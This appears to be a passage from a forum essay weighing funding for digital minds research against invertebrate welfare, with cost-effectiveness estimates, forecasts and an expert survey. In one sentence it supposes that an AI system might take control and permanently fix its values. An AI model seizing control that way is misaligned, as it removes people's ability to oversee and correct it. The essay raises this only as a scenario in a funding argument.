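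For the digital side, he assumed that a computation produces as much welfare in a machine as in a healthy human brain. He took the brain to perform 10^15 operations a second, or about 3.16 × 10^22 a year. If a year in full health is worth one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), each operation is worth about 3.17 × 10^−23 QALYs. The best-value chip on a list from November 2023 performed 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, which gives

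4.2 × 10^18 × 3.17 × 10^−23 ≈ 1.33 × 10^−4 QALYs per dollar.

For the animal side of the comparison, he used a fund that reduces human deaths. When more people survive, they eat more food and farmers use more land to grow it. He estimated that this land then holds fewer ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes, and calculated that each dollar prevents about 5 billion years of soil animals' lives. He guessed that these lives are bad on the whole, so preventing them is a benefit. He also assumed that an animal's capacity for welfare rises with the square root of its neuron count. The result was about 70,000 QALYs per dollar, or 530 million times the digital figure.

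The computing power a dollar buys would have to double 29 times for digital welfare to catch up. At the 2006 to 2023 rate of one doubling every 2.1 years, that would take about 61 years. Grilo expected it to take longer because present chip technology may allow only about six to ten more doublings before it reaches physical limits.

The animal side depends on guesses that soil animals have bad lives and that more farmland means fewer of them. Grilo has since become very uncertain about both. If only one is wrong, the fund does harm on the same enormous scale. He now recommends research on soil animals, and on comparing the welfare of animals, microorganisms and AI systems, over paying for changes in land use. One forum commenter doubted that even a thousand researchers with a thousand years could find out whether a nematode's life is worth living.

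Grilo's use of the square root also matters a great deal. A nematode has about 300 neurons and a human about 86 billion. If capacity for welfare rose in direct proportion to the number of neurons, a nematode would count for about 1/17,000 as much as Grilo assumed.

Grilo's treatment of digital minds is a bigger problem for anyone deciding between grants. He estimated the value of paying to run chips that are as happy as a healthy person. No funder in the field does this; they pay for research and policy work that might change how companies build and treat millions of systems. Grilo accepted that there were probably better options than running chips. But when a commenter asked about norms that might prevent suffering decades from now, he replied that this would be like someone 61 years ago trying to influence digital welfare today.

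His own calculation shows how much this choice matters. Even if soil animals count for nothing, the fund's benefits to humans alone make it about 1,100 times as cost-effective as running the chips. The method would therefore rank a good health charity far above digital minds.

The estimate doesn't help the case for shrimp either. Grilo (2025) calculated in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* that soil ants and termites outnumber farmed shrimp by about 650,000 to one, and argued that projects for soil animals receive far less money. A donor who accepts his reasoning should take money from shrimp as well as from AI systems. Most donors to either field would probably refuse, as Abraham Rowe did when he left out nematodes.

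### Gooen's argument for waiting

In the 2024 dispute, Ozzie Gooen argued that digital minds could wait until after AGI, when people would have better tools for studying them. He said he was not an expert on digital minds. He thought researchers should study how societies get stuck with false beliefs in general before focusing on digital minds in particular.

Delaney, in *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, gives a fuller version of the argument before replying to it. It holds that consciousness is a notoriously hard problem, and that any digital minds that exist today are very few compared with those that may exist later. AI systems that surpass people at philosophy and neuroscience could do the equivalent of millions of years of research in months or years. If so, researchers who start now would be spending scarce money on slow progress.

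This plan requires somebody to stop and think at the right moment, and Delaney describes two ways that might not happen. A small group or an AI system might take control and permanently fix its values without much thought. Or nobody might take control, and many groups could expand into space with whatever opinions about digital minds they already held. In both cases, people's earlier beliefs would matter a lot. Delaney thinks the chance of a long and wise period of reflection makes present work a few times less valuable, but not hundreds of times.

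Delaney also gives a numerical argument for waiting. Suppose a future that follows wise reflection is worth 100 and one without it is worth 5. Making the worse future 1% better adds 0.05. Making the better future one percentage point more likely adds 0.01 × (100 − 5), or 0.95, which is 19 times as much. On these figures, donors should try to bring about the reflection, perhaps through AI safety work, instead of preparing for its absence. The calculation changes if the worse future contains so much suffering that its value is far below zero, which Delaney considers possible.

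A commenter on JWS's post questioned whether better tools would help as much as Gooen expected. An advanced AI might be very good at drawing conclusions from people's assumptions about consciousness but no better than people at choosing those assumptions. If so, waiting for better tools would speed up the reasoning without settling the question.

Delaney admits that well-meant early rules could be mistaken and hard to remove. Birnbaum suggests that people often abandon moral concern when it requires sacrifice. In that case, early norms might not last long enough to do good or harm.

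Delaney would postpone most of the hard technical and philosophical research, but pay now for training, strategy and modest company policies such as letting models leave conversations. Companies may resist such policies more when their systems bring in more revenue. Gooen's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a fellowship on theories of consciousness than to a field-building grant.

It is weaker still against work on shrimp. A more capable AI might also find out whether shrimp feel pain, but farms would kill hundreds of billions of them each year in the meantime. If Gooen is right that AI systems will suffer little before AGI, delay would harm them much less than it harms shrimp. The main dispute is whether decisions made in the next few years will last, and the history of factory farming is only suggestive evidence. Another commenter on JWS's post pointed out that people design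 AI systems, so they may have more influence over how these systems turn out than early farm reformers had over animals.

### Shiller's forecast

The abstract of Shiller's report says that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, but the median in the full report is 1.3 billion. Both figures may include many systems that feel nothing, because Shiller counts systems by their visible traits.

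For his forecast by use, he estimated how many customers would want virtual friends, therapists, game characters, robot pets, replacements for office workers and so on. For his forecast by chips, he assigned digital minds 0.01% of projected computing power in a moderate scenario and 0.1% in an optimistic one.

| Year | By use, median | By use, 97.5th percentile | By chips, moderate | By chips, optimistic |
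|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The two medium forecasts for 2050 are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the chip method's result depends on the share that Shiller chose. With a share ten times as large and faster growth in computing, the method gives more than 100 times as many digital minds.

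Shiller expects the number of digital minds to depend less on the supply of chips than on whether people want machines that behave like persons, and whether companies use such systems for office work or prefer specialised tools with no personality. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy, so a population of conscious systems could grow very quickly if companies had a reason to create them. But if design choices affect the number this much, people who want fewer digital minds could try to change those choices, and early work might have a large effect.

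Even at the median estimate for 2050, farmed shrimp, at today's numbers, would outnumber digital minds by about 170 to one. Digital minds would still have more at stake in total if a typical one had more than 170 times a shrimp's expected capacity for welfare. People who think an AI system could be as conscious as a person will find this easy to believe, while those who think it only imitates a person will dismiss it.

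### The expert survey

Caviola and Saad asked 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind more strictly than Shiller did, as a computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

About half of the respondents put the odds for 2050 at even or better, and the average estimate was 48.8%. Many allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would prevent people from ever creating digital minds, so they would presumably have given higher figures if asked to assume no such catastrophe.

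The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them partly through digital minds research groups and professional contacts, and they warn that people who consider the subject important are probably over-represented. Caviola said in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that they used a mixed group because few people study digital minds professionally.

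The answers differed by background. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among people in AI, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to establish much, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people who believe in digital minds are more likely to study them. However, Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent also gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. The American public gave the same date. AI researchers have no special knowledge of consciousness, though, and they could agree with the public because both groups were guessing.

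The survey allows a rough comparison between digital minds and farmed shrimp. Asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its arrival. With a 40% chance of arrival by 2040, the expected capacity by about 2045 is that of 400 million humans. Muehlhauser gives crabs a 20% chance of being conscious. If the same chance applies to each of the 230 billion shrimp on farms, the expected number of conscious shrimp is 46 billion. Digital minds and shrimp would then have equal expected welfare capacity if a conscious shrimp had about 0.9% of a human's capacity. Using the forecasters' 15% instead of 40% lowers that figure to about 0.3%.

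A donor who thinks a shrimp matters a thousandth as much as a person would conclude that digital minds have more at stake, but a donor who puts the figure at 2% would conclude the opposite. The comparison also covers only capacity for welfare. The respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives, and a high capacity for welfare doesn't show that a grant made today would improve those lives.

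### Larger fields as the real competition

AI welfare and invertebrate welfare are both tiny fields compared with AI safety and farmed animal welfare. The midpoint estimates for shrimp, insects and digital minds add up to about $6 million a year, compared with roughly $200 million for farmed animals. Birnbaum estimates that AI safety has a few hundred million dollars and a few thousand researchers, although another estimate counted only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Delaney thinks AI safety receives 50 to 100 times as much money as AI welfare.

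Redirecting one per cent of the money for farmed animals would more than triple spending on insect welfare, and redirecting one per cent of the money for AI safety would roughly double spending on digital minds. Someone who wants both small fields to grow could therefore do more by persuading donors in the larger fields to fund them than by arguing over how to divide the money they already have.

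Delaney considers money for AI welfare fairly easy to find but researchers scarce, and thinks AI safety loses a lot when people leave it for AI welfare. Some respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also expected the two fields to compete for funding, talent and regulators' attention. A machine learning researcher who joins an AI welfare group such as Eleos is more likely to have otherwise worked in AI safety than in insect research.

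But not every donor can influence a $200 million field. Someone with $100,000 who cares about neglected beings may be choosing between a shrimp project and a digital minds fellowship, and Macroscopic and Rethink Priorities have to divide limited budgets between animals and AI. The comparison is still useful to them. How much the comparison matters to everyone else depends on whether donors to the larger fields would move even 1% of their money.

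### Sebo's case for concern for both

Jeff Sebo, who works in both fields at New York University, argues for extending moral consideration to animals and artificial systems. He holds that if a being has a real chance of mattering morally, people should give its interests some weight even before anyone proves that it can feel. For AI, Sebo and Robert Long, now at Eleos, used a very low threshold, a one-in-a-thousand chance that some systems will be conscious by 2030, and thought the true chance was much higher.

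*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Sebo co-wrote, calls AI welfare a realistic possibility in the near future. When the biologist Richard Dawkins started a public argument about AI consciousness in 2026, Sebo said that current systems were unlikely to be conscious but that Dawkins was right to keep an open mind, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*.

Someone who accepts this reasoning for AI systems can't easily reject it for insects. But it only establishes that both deserve some weight. It applies whether the chance of sentience is one in a thousand or one in five, so a donor still has to decide how much money each should get. *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, from Rethink Priorities, describes the risk that people who wrongly believe AI systems are conscious will help machines at the expense of humans and other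 animals.

Concern for one group can also help the other. The European Union's code of practice for AI lists risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider, as people from animal groups such as Anima International had recommended. Research methods transfer less easily between animals and AI. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that signs such as tending a wound are good evidence of sentience in animals, but that language models can imitate signs like these.

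Sebo's critics and supporters may differ mainly over whether people have a fixed amount of compassion. If they do, a campaign for AI systems could weaken one for shrimp. But caring about one unfamiliar kind of mind might make it easier to care about another, in which case the two campaigns could strengthen each other. Neither side has produced a study that settles the question.

### Movement between the fields

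No funder appears to have said publicly that it cut animal work to pay for digital minds research, or the reverse. Good Ventures stopped funding work on both shrimp and digital minds in 2024, planned to spend the shrimp money on other farmed animals, and has since reopened only digital minds. Reopening only one area is unequal treatment, but it isn't a transfer of money from animals to digital minds. The Navigation Fund kept its animal grants when its digital minds work moved to Astera.

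Organisations have more often added digital minds to their animal work than replaced it. The clearest case is AI for Animals, which changed its name to Sentient Futures in 2025 and began covering digital minds as well. It then held conferences on AI, animals and digital minds in London and New York. Animals now share its programme with AI systems, but the conferences may also introduce animal issues to people who would never have attended an event about farming.

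Some researchers have broadened their work in the same way. Birch, who shared the Queen Mary grant for animal sentience, has since written about AI consciousness. Studying language models leaves him less time to study crabs, but there is no sign that he has given up his work on animals, which is also the reason people take his views on AI seriously.

Data from the forum's debate week come closest to measuring how much attention AI welfare takes from other subjects. Tremlett found that the event did not noticeably increase the total time people spent on the site, so most of the 127 hours that readers gave to AI welfare probably came from other posts. He did not report which subjects lost readers. According to *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, forum users later chose a topic that covers both fields, whether a world in which AI goes well for humans would also go well for other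 sentient beings.
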